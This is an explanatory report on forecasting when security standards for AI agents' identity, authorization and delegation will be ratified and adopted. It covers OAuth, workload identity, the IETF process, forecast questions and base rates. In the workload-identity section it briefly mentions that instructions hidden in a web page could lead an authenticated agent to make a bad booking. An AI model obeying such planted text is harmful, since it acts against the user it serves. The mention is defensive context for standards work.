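# Forecasting how fast security standards for AI agents can be ratified and adopted

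## Agent identity, authorization, and how a specification becomes a standard

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems, with limited human supervision, to reach a goal. Agents answer email, change code and buy things, often in systems that their users don't own. The owners of those systems need to know what is accessing them and what to let it do. Engineers solved this problem for people and ordinary programs with published standards, which are technical documents that any company can follow so that its products work with others. Engineers are still writing the standards for agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources in *AI Identity* and found no single standard that covers the whole life of an agent's identity.

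A forecast of when the missing standards will arrive has to start with what they must do and how a draft becomes a standard. The example of a single trip illustrates most of what they must do.

### One trip, two agents

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book her three days in Lisbon for under €900, and the agent starts by reading her calendar. Before sharing any data, the calendar provider has to establish whether the request comes from the woman, her agent, or a stranger's program using a stolen password. Proving who or what is making a request is called authentication. The provider also has to know whom the agent is acting for, because it holds many people's calendars, and what limits apply. The agent needs to see her free and busy times for next month, but it doesn't need the power to delete her meetings. Deciding what an authenticated party may do is called authorization.

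Next the agent calls a booking service run by a company that has never dealt with the agent or its maker. The booking costs money, so the limits on the agent now include a maximum price. If the woman changes her mind halfway through, she needs a way to revoke the permission, and the revocation must reach the booking service before it charges her card.

Finally, the agent hands the hotel search to a second agent, which a third company operates. Delegation is one party passing some of its authority to another, and it has now happened twice, from the woman to her agent and from her agent to the hotel agent. The hotel's website receives a request from a program the woman has never heard of. If that program books a suite for €1,400, it is not obvious who is responsible.

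Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, uses a very similar case and suggests that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. Technical standards can help produce a reliable record of who held which authority and what they did with it, but they cannot determine who pays. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no jurisdiction has yet set up a liability framework for autonomous agents.

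The quickest way to make the trip work is to skip all these questions and give the agent a static API key, a long secret string that the booking service issues once and the agent's maker pastes into a configuration file. Giving the agent the woman's password has much the same effect. In August 2026, *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explained that anyone who gets hold of the key can make the call, so the key doesn't prove the caller's identity. It usually gives access to the whole interface, so it sets no useful limits. It also doesn't identify the woman the agent is acting for. If ten agents share one key, the booking service's log shows one caller, and cancelling the key for one agent cuts off the other nine.

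### How OAuth issues a limited token

OAuth is the widely used family of standards by which an application gets limited access to an account without the user's password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, sets out four roles. In the calendar step, the woman is the resource owner and her agent is the client. The calendar itself sits on a resource server. An authorization server, which the calendar provider may also run, decides on requests and issues tokens. The most common sequence goes like this:

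1. The agent asks for permission to read the calendar by sending the woman's browser to the authorization server.
2. She logs in there, sees what the agent is asking for and approves it. The authorization server sends the agent a short code that represents her approval. The agent never sees her password.
3. The agent presents the code to the authorization server and authenticates itself with its own credentials.
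4. The authorization server checks both and issues an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope ("read free and busy times") and a particular lifetime.
5. The agent sends the token to the calendar along with its request.
6. The calendar checks the token and, if it is valid, returns the data.

The token works well for this one step because it can identify both the agent and the user, and it limits what the agent may do and for how long. The woman can also revoke it without affecting any other program she uses.

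It has weaknesses even here. An ordinary token is a "bearer" token, which anyone holding it can use, although NIST points to an extension that makes the holder prove possession of a matching cryptographic key. Scopes also tend to be coarse. A typical scope is "make bookings", while a limit such as "one refundable room, under €900 in total" requires a newer extension that fewer services support. Step 2 also depends on the woman's attention. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) expects users to face thousands of such requests as agents multiply and to start approving them by reflex.

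Overall, South judges OAuth favourably when the agent stays inside a single trust domain, meaning a set of systems under one organisation's security rules, and works while the user waits. South judges it less favourably when an agent crosses between organisations or keeps working long after the user has gone. In the Lisbon trip, the agent crosses between organisations, and it could easily keep working long after the user has gone.

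### How workload identity differs

Step 3 above assumes that the agent has its own credentials. One way to supply them is workload identity, a verifiable identity issued to a running piece of software rather than to a person.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that an agent is a workload and should get its identity as other workloads do. They use SPIFFE, an open framework that many companies already run in their data centres. When a program starts up, a provisioning service checks facts about it, such as which machine it is on and how the operator deployed it, against local policy. If they match, the service issues a credential containing a unique name for the workload and a public key. The program holds the matching private key and proves its identity by signing with it, so no reusable secret travels across the network. The credential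 expires soon, and the service replaces it automatically. This arrangement avoids static API keys, which Kasselman and colleagues call an "antipattern" for agents.

A workload credential identifies the calling program to the booking service but doesn't establish what that program may do or for whom. The two technologies are therefore used together, with the agent using its workload credential in step 3 to get an OAuth token that carries the woman's permission. Otsuka and colleagues add a more basic limit, that the credential authenticates the running process but not its next action. This matters more for an agent than for a payroll program, because instructions hidden in the text of a hotel page could cause an authenticated agent to make a bad booking.

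The name in the credential is also meaningful only to those who trust its issuer. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) describes a more general version of the SPIFFE approach in which every name belongs to one trust domain. The booking service must therefore decide whether to trust the domain of the agent's maker before it can use the name. Engineers also don't fully agree on what the name should identify. If ten thousand copies of the travel agent are running at once, they might share one identity or each have their own. Flanagan reports that specialists were still discussing the distinction between a piece of software and one running instance of it at a standards meeting in San Francisco shortly before December 2026.

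### Delegation across several agents and organisations

Existing standards cope worst with the last stage of the trip, where authority passes through more than one agent and more than one company.

The nearest tool is token exchange, an OAuth extension from January 2020. A program can trade one token at an authorization server for another, typically narrower, that suits the next service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) separates two ways of doing this. In impersonation, the new token names only the woman, so the next service cannot detect that an agent is involved. In delegation, the token names both her and the agent acting for her, which is listed in an "actor" field. Actor fields can nest, so the token that reaches the hotel could name the hotel agent as the current actor and, inside that entry, the travel agent as the previous one.

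This records the chain but does little to check it. Under the IETF rules for the actor field, a service deciding on access may consider only the token's main contents and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) object in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange also provides no way to preserve the chain from one exchange to the next or check that nobody has altered it.

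Revocation breaks down at the same point. Jones notes that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one depends on the system. If the woman cancelled her travel agent's access, the hotel agent's token might keep working until it expired.

Delegation is harder between companies because the hotel's authorization server has no basis for accepting a token issued by another company's server. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a two-stage exchange, in which the agent first obtains a grant from a server on its own side and then presents it to the server on the other side. That works if the second server already trusts the first. Even then, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds no consistent way in the existing specifications to show who is acting for whom in the various kinds of token involved.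 Otsuka and colleagues want a rule that each handover must narrow the permissions and never widen them, plus a standard way for any service in the chain to verify that it did, but no such standard is in use.

People who work on this disagree about how much is missing from existing standards. Lombardo, in *Assembly Required*, says "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap", meaning that nearly all the parts exist and somebody needs to show how they fit together. The OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* is more pessimistic, saying that today's frameworks were not designed with chains of agents in mind. Otsuka and colleagues go further and call for basic research, arguing that engineering alone will not close the gaps. This disagreement matters for forecasting because a document that combines finished parts should be quicker to agree on than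 a new protocol, and much quicker than a standard that depends on unsolved research. Lombardo seems right about the single-agent steps of the trip. The case is weaker for the handover to the hotel agent, and Lombardo's own article lists four new drafts that came out of the assembly work, including one for carrying authority across a trust boundary.

### The path through the IETF

Most of the documents above come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body for internet protocols, including OAuth. Standards bodies publish technical standards under set rules of consensus or voting. The IETF has no formal membership, and its working groups decide by "rough consensus", which means the chairs judge whether the group has dealt with the serious objections, even if a few people remain unhappy.

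A specification starts as an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit. The draft has no standing as a standard and expires after six months unless its authors revise it. Kasselman and colleagues' document was at this stage in July 2026. Its authors work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, and those affiliations may help it later.

The next step is working group adoption. A working group has a written charter that sets its scope and target dates. Its chairs ask the mailing list whether the group should adopt a draft. If the list agrees, the group takes control of the text from the authors, and the file gets a new name beginning with "draft-ietf-". The name change is one of the easiest signals to watch for, but it comes early in the process. The WIMSE group had adopted its architecture document by April 2024, when the first group version was published (Salowey,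 Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2024). Nearly two years later, the public status page for Salowey and colleagues' seventh revision still showed no steering-group review under way.

When the chairs think the text is ready, they announce a working group last call for final objections, which usually lasts about two weeks. If someone raises a serious objection, the authors revise the draft, and some drafts go through more than one last call. Afterwards, a volunteer called the document shepherd summarizes the draft's history, including any unresolved disputes, and the group sends the draft to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG).

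The IESG consists of the area directors, who each oversee one field such as security or routing. One of them reviews the draft and then opens a last call to the whole IETF, again normally two weeks for a working group document. Specialist reviewers also read it during the last call. After that, the directors ballot, and any of them can enter a "Discuss", which blocks the document until the authors resolve the point or the director withdraws the objection. People outside the group often first read the text closely at this stage, which can take a few weeks or many months.

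After approval, professional editors prepare the text and the authors check it. The editors hold back any document that depends on an unpublished one. This can delay drafts for agents, because they build on each other. Kasselman and colleagues' essential references, for example, include an OAuth draft that was also unfinished.

The finished document gets a number and becomes an RFC, part of the IETF's permanent series. Its text never changes after that, so any substantive correction needs a new RFC. Some RFCs are standards, and others are only informational. OAuth 1.0 was an informational RFC, while Hardt's OAuth 2.0 was on the standards track. Kasselman and colleagues mark their draft as informational, as do the WIMSE architects, so neither document would be an IETF standard in the strict sense even if it became an RFC.

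### Other standards bodies, NIST and vendors

Other organisations finish a document in different ways, and the differences affect how predictable the last stretch is.

| Organisation | Who decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenID Foundation | Members vote after a 60-day public review | Final Specification |
| W3C (web standards) | Member organisations review the text, and the group must show that implementations work | Recommendation |
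| ISO | National standards bodies vote, one vote per country | International Standard |
| CEN, CENELEC and ETSI (Europe) | National standards bodies cast weighted votes | European Standard |
| NIST | The agency decides, usually after public comment | For agents, guidance |
| A vendor | The company or the project's maintainers decide | A new version |

Under the European route, unlike the others, products that follow a standard are legally presumed to comply with the matching law once the European Commission has requested the standard and then cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

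NIST writes binding standards for US federal agencies in some fields, but for AI agents it is planning a practice guide that shows companies how to use existing standards (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The first phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not yet help with the hotel's side of the Lisbon trip.

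A vendor specification, first written and shipped by one or a few companies, can change as fast as its maintainers like. The first design of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to tools and data, had no authentication, and its maintainers added it in a later version.

### Ratification and adoption

A specification is ratified when a standards body formally publishes it as final. Adoption is the use of a specification in running systems, measured as a share of the systems it could apply to. (The IETF's "working group adoption" does not refer to use.) Adoption quite often comes before ratification.

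OAuth itself was deployed before it was standardized. A small ad hoc group produced version 1.0, companies deployed it, and the 2012 standard was based on that experience. Its successor, OAuth 2.1, has taken longer to settle. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2020) was an individual draft in July 2020, and the IETF's 2021 version was already a working group document. In February 2026 Booth and colleagues still called it a draft, while noting that MCP follows it. So developers who built agent connections to the MCP rules were relying on an unratified draft more than five years old. Companies also adopted workload identity before the WIMSE documents were final. Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake all let customers' software log in with workload credentials instead of static keys.

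Token exchange, by contrast, has offered a standard way to name the agent alongside the user since January 2020, yet in October 2025 South found that agents often still act in ways a service cannot distinguish from the user. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, more than thirteen years after the OAuth 2.0 standard. These are percentages of organisations, not agents, and many of the agents are probably quite new, so the figures are a poor measure of how long adoption takes. They do show that a finished standard can go unused while organisations keep relying on shared keys.

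## Defining the event to be forecast

The answer to "When will there be a standard for agent identity?" depends on what counts as a standard. For example, a draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes how agents should identify themselves and get permission. A forecaster who predicted March 2026 could cite the draft's first publication and a page from SecureW2, a company that sells digital certificates, titled *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*. A forecaster who predicted September could cite the IETF's record, which by then showed that the WIMSE working group had adopted the draft. A stricter forecaster would wait for an RFC, and an even stricter one would object that an informational RFC is not a standard.

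To be scored, a forecasting question needs one event, one deadline and one public record that shows whether the event happened in time. It also needs rules for ambiguous cases, set before anyone makes a forecast, because people argue about those cases once they have a forecast to defend.

### A ladder of events

| Event | Record that settles it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Working group adoption | The IETF's document database shows "Adopted by a WG" | The text may change completely or never be finished |
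| Submission to the steering group (IESG) | The database shows "Publication Requested" | Reviewers may send it back |
| RFC publication | The RFC Editor's page gives a number, a date and a status | Whether it is a standard, and whether anyone uses it |
| Final OpenID specification | The foundation announces that members approved a Final Specification | Use (an approved "Implementer's Draft" is an earlier stage) |
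| Final NIST guide | NIST's publication page lists it as final | Whether companies follow the advice |
| European standard with legal effect | The Official Journal cites it | How many products comply |
| Stable vendor release | The project's site lists the version as current, not draft | How long it will last |
| Stated share of systems in use | A published measurement says what it counted, and when | Whether the systems are configured well |

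Only the IETF events form a sequence. The others are separate endings, and most documents will reach just one of them.

Confusing one milestone with the next can move a forecast by a year or more. IETF charters usually set target dates for submission to the IESG rather than for publication. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* charter sets a July 2026 target for submitting the architecture document. A forecaster who compares that date with the eventual RFC date will mistake the time taken by IESG review and editing for delay by the working group.

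A vendor release is easy to date, because MCP's maintainers name each version after its release date, but it is less final. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* presents the 28 July 2026 version as a break with the earlier design, so software built to the previous "stable" version may need rewriting.

### An RFC may not be a standard

In *Not All RFCs are Standards*, Huitema, Postel and Crocker (1995) complained of a "regrettably well spread misconception" that publication as an RFC confers recognition. They thought it conferred about as much as publication in an ordinary journal. An RFC's standing depends on the status on its first page. Standards-track RFCs are specifications that the IETF has agreed on for others to implement. An informational RFC may record a protocol that one company developed privately or a proposal that never won enough support for the standards track,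 or it may just explain something.

Kasselman and colleagues wrote an explanatory draft, but its informational label could still change. The July 2026 text includes a promise of "best current practices", and Best Current Practice is a separate RFC category that does carry the IETF's consensus. The IETF's record for the original draft now lists no intended status. A forecaster can avoid this problem by asking when the document will become an RFC of any status and leaving out the word "standard".

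Other WIMSE documents, such as the draft *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026), are intended for the standards track. The IETF charter labels each planned document with an intended status, which is "proposed standard" for the token formats and exchange protocol. That is the entry level of the standards track, and the charter sets no higher target. A forecasting question that required the top level, "Internet Standard", could resolve no even if the group delivered everything it had promised.

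The opposite mistake is to ask only whether the WIMSE group will publish "an RFC". According to the IETF minutes of the group's July 2026 meeting, its most advanced document was one on existing workload identity practices, which was already with an area director for review. Publishing that document would resolve the question yes while the credentials were still unfinished.

### Press reports and official records

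The SecureW2 article calls the document a draft but also claims that it "mandates" cryptographic credentials. The draft does use "MUST" many times, but this binds only people who choose to follow the document, which in March 2026 represented the views of four engineers. Every Internet-Draft carries a notice that people should cite it only as "work in progress". Another SecureW2 page, *What Is IETF AIMS?*, correctly says that the draft is not "a formal or endorsed Internet Standard". Sapp, chief technology officer of the identity company Aembit, warns in *AIMS* that the draft may never become an RFC. Vendors' pages are therefore sometimes right, but they are a poor way to settle a question.

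A clearer error followed a "birds of a feather" session in July 2026, which the IETF held to find out whether a protocol for communication between agents deserved a working group. A week later Hayes (2026), in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, reported that the group "was chartered with strong consensus". The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record a show of hands of 154 to 51 for forming a group, marked "Not binding", and another of 124 to 38 against the proposed scope. A working group exists only once the IESG has approved its charter. At the start of July the official page, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)*, read "Not chartered yet", and a show of hands could not change that. Hayes also explains that the charter still needed rewriting and IESG review. A forecast of the chartering date would have been resolved wrongly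 if it had relied on the press report.

Official records can also mislead if a question depends on a document's name. Kasselman and colleagues' draft has advanced a stage and continues under the new file name draft-ietf-wimse-aims, but the IETF database now marks the original file "Expired & archived", as if the work had failed. (AIMS, for Agent Identity Management System, is the draft's name for its model.) Different proposals can also have the same name. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals called AAuth. Dick Hardt's has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. The question "Will AAuth be ratified?" could therefore resolve yes for one and no for the other. It is safer to define the event by what the document must do, and to track the document through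 changes of name.

### An architecture without delegation

A working group can publish a document with a broad title and leave the hardest part of the problem for later. The WIMSE charter requires the architecture document to define common terms, set out a threat model and describe two or three scenarios. Even if the group finished all of that, the hotel in the Lisbon example would still have no standard way to check the authority that the travel agent passed to the hotel agent.

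The charter gives part of that job to a separate protocol for exchanging tokens at security boundaries, which the group was due to submit in November 2025. None of the seven drafts in the IETF's June 2026 list of the group's work was about token exchange. At the July meeting, individuals presented proposals on delegation that the group had not adopted. One concerned sub-agents that use the identity of the agent that launched them, so that their requests appear to the receiving service to come from a single caller. Another would let an agent reach a user's data in other organisations' systems when the user is unavailable, and several attendees thought it belonged with the OAuth group. In August, *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) was still setting out the problem and the requirements for a solution.

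Delegation across organisations therefore needs a separate question. The communication protocol will not settle it either, because the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, the proposal for the July session, leaves any changes to OAuth and workload identity to the groups already working on them.

### Counting systems in use

It will never be possible to measure how widely some documents are used. API Evangelist, a website about programming interfaces, points out that Kasselman and colleagues' draft defines no new protocol. An internet scan therefore could not distinguish companies that followed the draft from those that combined the same parts on their own. Use of OAuth is easier to observe. Kasselman and colleagues describe an existing extension that lets a tool server publish the address of the authorization server that protects it, and a scanner can request that address.

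Choosing the denominator for an adoption rate is harder. IAMDevBox's *IETF AIMS* cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers that found only 8.5% used OAuth. That analysis counted software projects, and a server that runs only on its developer's laptop has little need for OAuth. The share could be very different among servers that agents reach over the internet.

Even among remote servers, whether OAuth has a majority can depend on which servers are counted. Suppose a scan finds 1,000 remote servers, of which 400 use OAuth, 300 use static keys and 300 let anyone in. OAuth's share is 40% of all the servers but 57% of those that restrict access. The question below counts all of them because a scan can't distinguish a server left open on purpose from one left open by mistake. Including the open servers makes it harder for OAuth to reach a majority.

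### Stating and scoring a forecast

A forecast of a date should give a median and an 80% interval. The median is the date the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too early or too late. The interval leaves a 10% chance that the event happens before the interval starts, and a 10% chance that the event happens after the interval ends or never happens.

The possibility that the event never happens matters for standards because groups abandon drafts. If a forecaster gives a document a 15% chance of never being published, there is no date by which she is 90% sure it will be published, so the upper end of her interval is "never". If that chance is above 50%, there is no median date either.

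Over many questions, about four in five of these intervals should contain the true date, but six questions are too few to test this properly. If the outcomes were independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have only a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of being right on all six, so one or two misses would be normal. The outcomes aren't independent, because many of the same engineers work on several of the drafts, so one delay could make several forecasts wrong at once.

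A forecaster could also capture every date by making the intervals very wide, so the interval score penalizes width. For an 80% interval, the score is the width plus ten times the distance of any miss, and lower is better. A 24-month interval that misses by three months scores 24 + 30 = 54, slightly worse than the 48 for a 48-month interval that contains the date.

For a yes/no question with a deadline, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst score, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that an RFC will appear by the deadline. She scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

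A forecaster also gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks the chance is 70% and says so, she expects to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% instead, she expects a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is what she would get by saying 50%.

### Six questions

For each question below, a forecaster can give either a median and interval for the date of the event or a probability that it happens by the deadline. A probability is more practical for the question about the share of servers, because nobody can observe the exact day on which a majority is reached.

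The official record overrides press reports. A document still counts if its name or working group changes. For RFCs the event is publication, so IESG approval alone is not enough. If a group abandons a document, the question stays open until the deadline and then resolves no, because cancelling the question would exclude the failures that a forecaster should have foreseen.

For the question on delegation, the table requires a document written for agents. General OAuth extensions, such as the two-stage exchange that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, already address access across organisations, but counting them would make the question much easier to satisfy without covering the chain of agents in the Lisbon trip. The communication question allows for different names because people at the July session proposed calling the work "agentsession" or describing it as "context propagation", and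 either could end up in the title.

| Question and deadline | Source of resolution | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Workload credentials.** Will the WIMSE credentials document be a standards-track RFC by 31 December 2027? | RFC Editor's page | An informational RFC does not count. If the group splits the document, every part that defines a credential format must be published. |
| **Agent architecture document.** Will "AI Agent Authentication and Authorization" (now draft-ietf-wimse-aims) be an RFC of any status by 31 December 2028? | RFC Editor's page | The general WIMSE architecture does not count. A merged document counts if it covers both authentication and authorization of AI agents. |
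| **OAuth extension across organisations.** Will a standards-track RFC define how a service checks authority passed to an agent from another organisation, by 31 December 2029? | RFC Editor's page and the RFC's abstract | The RFC must extend OAuth, and its abstract must name AI agents or autonomous software agents. General cross-domain extensions, requirements documents and OpenID specifications do not count. |
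| **Agent communication protocol.** Will a standards-track RFC define a protocol for sessions or shared context between AI agents, or between agents and tools, by 31 December 2030? | RFC Editor's page | Any IETF working group counts. A framework without a protocol does not, nor does an MCP release that the IETF has not published as an RFC. |
| **NIST practice guide.** Will NIST publish a final practice guide from its project on software and AI agent identity and authorization by 31 December 2028? | NIST's publication page | Drafts for comment, blog posts and guides from other projects do not count. One volume marked final is enough. |
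| **Majority use of OAuth.** Will more than half of publicly reachable remote MCP servers use OAuth-based authorization in the second half of 2027? | A scan of at least 1,000 servers made between 1 July and 31 December 2027, with a published method | Open servers count as not using OAuth; servers that accept both OAuth and static keys count as using it. The largest scan decides. Void if none appears by 30 June 2028. |

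## Base rates: how long past standards took

Anyone forecasting a date for one of the six questions needs a starting estimate before looking at the particular draft. This is usually a base rate, which is how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases. Base rates for the IETF are fairly easy to calculate because its public database records when authors posted each revision and when the IESG acted on it. It is harder to decide which past documents are comparable and to count the drafts that never became RFCs.

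### Twenty RFCs from 2018

Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, traced a random sample of 20 of that year's roughly 200 RFCs back to their first drafts. Three came through the Independent Stream, a route for documents that no working group has agreed on. The other 17 took 3 years and 4 months on average to be published. About 2 years and 10 months of that passed before the IETF-wide last call. Huitema counts all of this as working group time, although it includes the months before a group adopts the draft. The last call and IESG review took another three to four months, and editing took about as long. The authors' final check, nominally a 48-hour step, took more than a month on average.

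For comparison, Huitema drew 20 RFCs from 2008 and 20 from 1998:

| Year of publication | A quarter took less than | Half took less than | A quarter took more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 2008 | 2.4 years | 3.0 years | 4.6 years |
| 2018 | 2.0 years | 3.3 years | 4.2 years |

The quickest 2018 document took nine months, but it was an opinion piece about the domain name system that didn't need any group's agreement. The quickest protocol specification took 11 months and the slowest about five years. One Independent Stream document took six and a half years because its author first spent years trying to get it through a working group that eventually dropped it.

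Huitema warns that 20 documents are too few for general statistical techniques, but they are enough to give a rough range for the median. If 20 documents are drawn at random from a large population, there is about a 96% chance that the population's median lies between the 6th and 15th values in order of size. For the 2018 sample, those values are 771 and 1,524 days, or 2.1 and 4.2 years. The sample is therefore good evidence that a typical RFC took a few years, and that the process had slowed since 1998, when every sampled document with a known start date took less than two years. It can't show whether 2018 was slower than 2008. The evidence is even weaker for subgroups. Huitema found that informational documents took perhaps six months less than protocol specifications, but that comparison is based on seven documents of one kind and eight of the other.

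For a draft that a group has already adopted, the forecast should measure time from adoption. Huitema gives enough dates to calculate the time from adoption to publication for the 17 IETF documents, except that three had no separate adoption step, so their time is measured from the first draft. The median is 975 days, or 2 years and 8 months, and the middle half took between 21 and 40 months.

### How many drafts become RFCs

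Huitema's sample included only documents that had become RFCs. Huston (2024), in *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*, counted 39,719 Internet-Drafts since June 1989 and 8,225 RFCs over the same period, a success rate of 21%.

The rate covers all drafts, including those that no working group adopted, so it is much too low for an adopted draft. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*, a list of the OAuth group's documents, showed 34 RFCs, 16 open drafts and 10 expired drafts in June 2026. Of the 44 documents that had either become RFCs or expired, 77% were RFCs. An adopted draft's true chance of becoming an RFC may be a little lower, since some of the 16 open drafts have probably been delayed by problems that could stop them from being published.

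Huston also found that the IETF had 2,185 current drafts in February 2024, with an average age of 825 days. In August 2020, Huston (2020), in *The Making of an RFC in today's IETF*, had counted 1,866 drafts with an average age of 2 years and 17 days. These are the ages of unfinished drafts, some of which will never be finished, so they don't measure how long a draft takes to complete. The average also includes a few extreme cases, such as a draft that had been in circulation for more than 22 years.

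Huston estimates that an RFC takes six to eight years to produce, about twice Huitema's average. Huitema's figure seems more reliable because he publishes the dates behind it and a far larger dataset supports it. Using that dataset, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, found an average of 1,170 days (about 3.2 years) for 2020, up from 469 days in 2001. The document that prompted Huston's 2020 complaint about slowness had taken 29 months by then, which is less than the average.

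These studies are getting old, but the OAuth working group's document list roughly shows the current pace. The group published seven RFCs from 2023 to 2025, four of them in 2025. Clearing its 16 open drafts would take about seven years at the three-year average and four years at the 2025 rate. Both figures are probably too high, because seven of the 16 had already left the group for the IESG or the editors by June 2026. But editing may have become slower. The group's guidance for browser-based applications had apparently spent 343 days in the editors' queue, compared with an average of about 100 days for the IETF documents in Huitema's sample.

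### The OAuth family

Several of the agent drafts extend OAuth, so earlier OAuth documents are a closer comparison than a random RFC about routing.

*OAuth 2.0* (Hammer-Lahav, 2010), the working group's first draft of the core standard, dates from April 2010, two and a half years before the final version was published. PKCE, an extension from 2015, stops a malicious phone app from using an approval code it has intercepted. It began as *OAuth Transient Client Secret Extension for Public Clients* (Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal, 2013). The group's first draft had a new name, *Symmetric Proof of Possession for the OAuth Authorization Code Grant* (Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal, 2014).

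DPoP ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief can't use a stolen token without the key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstration of Proof-of-Possession at the Application Layer (DPoP)* (Bradley, Fett and colleagues, 2019) was the first draft.

| Document | First draft | First group version | Outcome | Months from first draft | Months from group version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | by April 2010 | April 2010 | RFC, October 2012 | at least 30 | 30 |
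| PKCE | July 2013 | August 2014 | RFC, September 2015 | 26 | 13 |
| DPoP | March 2019 | April 2020 | RFC, September 2023 | 54 | 41 |
| OAuth 2.1 | by July 2020 | by 2021 | Open in June 2026 | at least 71 | at least 54 |

For the three finished documents, the median time from group version to RFC is 30 months, with a range of 13 to 41. That is close to the 32 months in Huitema's sample, but both sets are small and the agreement could be chance. The table probably makes the group look faster than it is, because it omits token exchange, protected resource metadata (the extension a scanner can use to detect OAuth) and the group's best practice for OAuth security. The security document was on its 22nd revision in April 2023 and did not become an RFC until January 2025.

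According to the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, the draft waited a year for adoption and then spent 28 months in the working group, which sent it to the IESG in August 2022. The IETF-wide last call didn't end until January 2023. The IESG approved the text in April, and the RFC (Waite, Jones and colleagues, 2023) came out in September, 13 months after submission. A forecaster who added Huitema's averages for review and editing would have expected about seven months, because Huitema measures review from the last call and counts any earlier wait as working group time.

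The OAuth 2.1 entry in the table shows how far a standard can fall behind schedule. As late as spring 2026, the IETF's milestone list still gave July 2021 as the date for sending it to the IESG. The working group's new charter changed that date to December 2026. Even if the group meets the new date, OAuth 2.1 will reach the IESG more than five years late.

### Correcting for drafts that died or are still open

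The 30-month median covers only finished documents, so it leaves out OAuth 2.1, which has no publication date. This creates survivorship bias because the slowest documents and the failures are excluded. Huitema acknowledges the same problem in his own sample and suggests studying 20 randomly chosen abandoned drafts.

A survival estimate can use drafts that are still unpublished. The standard method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, works through the ages at which drafts were published, from youngest to oldest. If n drafts were still waiting at a given age and d of them became RFCs, the method multiplies the share still unpublished by (1 − d/n). A draft that is still open today counts among those waiting up to its current age and then drops out of the calculation, because we know only that it takes at least that long.

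Of seven example OAuth documents, three are the published ones in the table, with OAuth 2.0 counted from its group version. Two were still open in June 2026: OAuth 2.1, at 71 months, and *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2023), at 35 months. The other two were abandoned. *OAuth 2.0 Proof-of-Possession (PoP) Security Architecture* (Hunt, Richer and colleagues, 2014) described ways to stop thieves from using stolen tokens. Its last revision came after 27 months, although the group had already sent it to the IESG. *OAuth 2.0 Proof-of-Possession* (Bradley, Hunt and colleagues, 2014), a related draft on distributing keys, lasted 59 months.

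| Month | Event | Drafts waiting just before | Share unpublished just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | PKCE becomes an RFC | 7 | 6/7 = 86% |
| 30 | OAuth 2.0 becomes an RFC | 6 | 86% × 5/6 = 71% |
| 35 | Transaction Tokens drops out, still open | 5 | 71% |
| 54 | DPoP becomes an RFC | 4 | 71% × 3/4 = 54% |
| 71 | OAuth 2.1 drops out, still open | 3 | 54% |

The share still unpublished stays above 50% throughout the 71 months, so the estimate has no median within that period. Using only the three RFCs would have given a median of 30 months.

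The two dead drafts stay in the "waiting" column to the end because the method assumes that a draft that drops out has the same prospects as the drafts that remain. That is reasonable for Transaction Tokens, but a dead draft has no prospects. If the two dead drafts dropped out at months 27 and 59, the share unpublished after DPoP would be 6/7 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 46%, and the median would be 54 months. Those figures would estimate how long publication would take if groups never abandoned drafts, but a forecast with a deadline has to count abandoned drafts as unpublished.

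The seven cases illustrate the arithmetic, and the 54% is not suitable as a base rate. Of the five cases that reached an end, two (40%) failed, compared with 23% in the group's full record.

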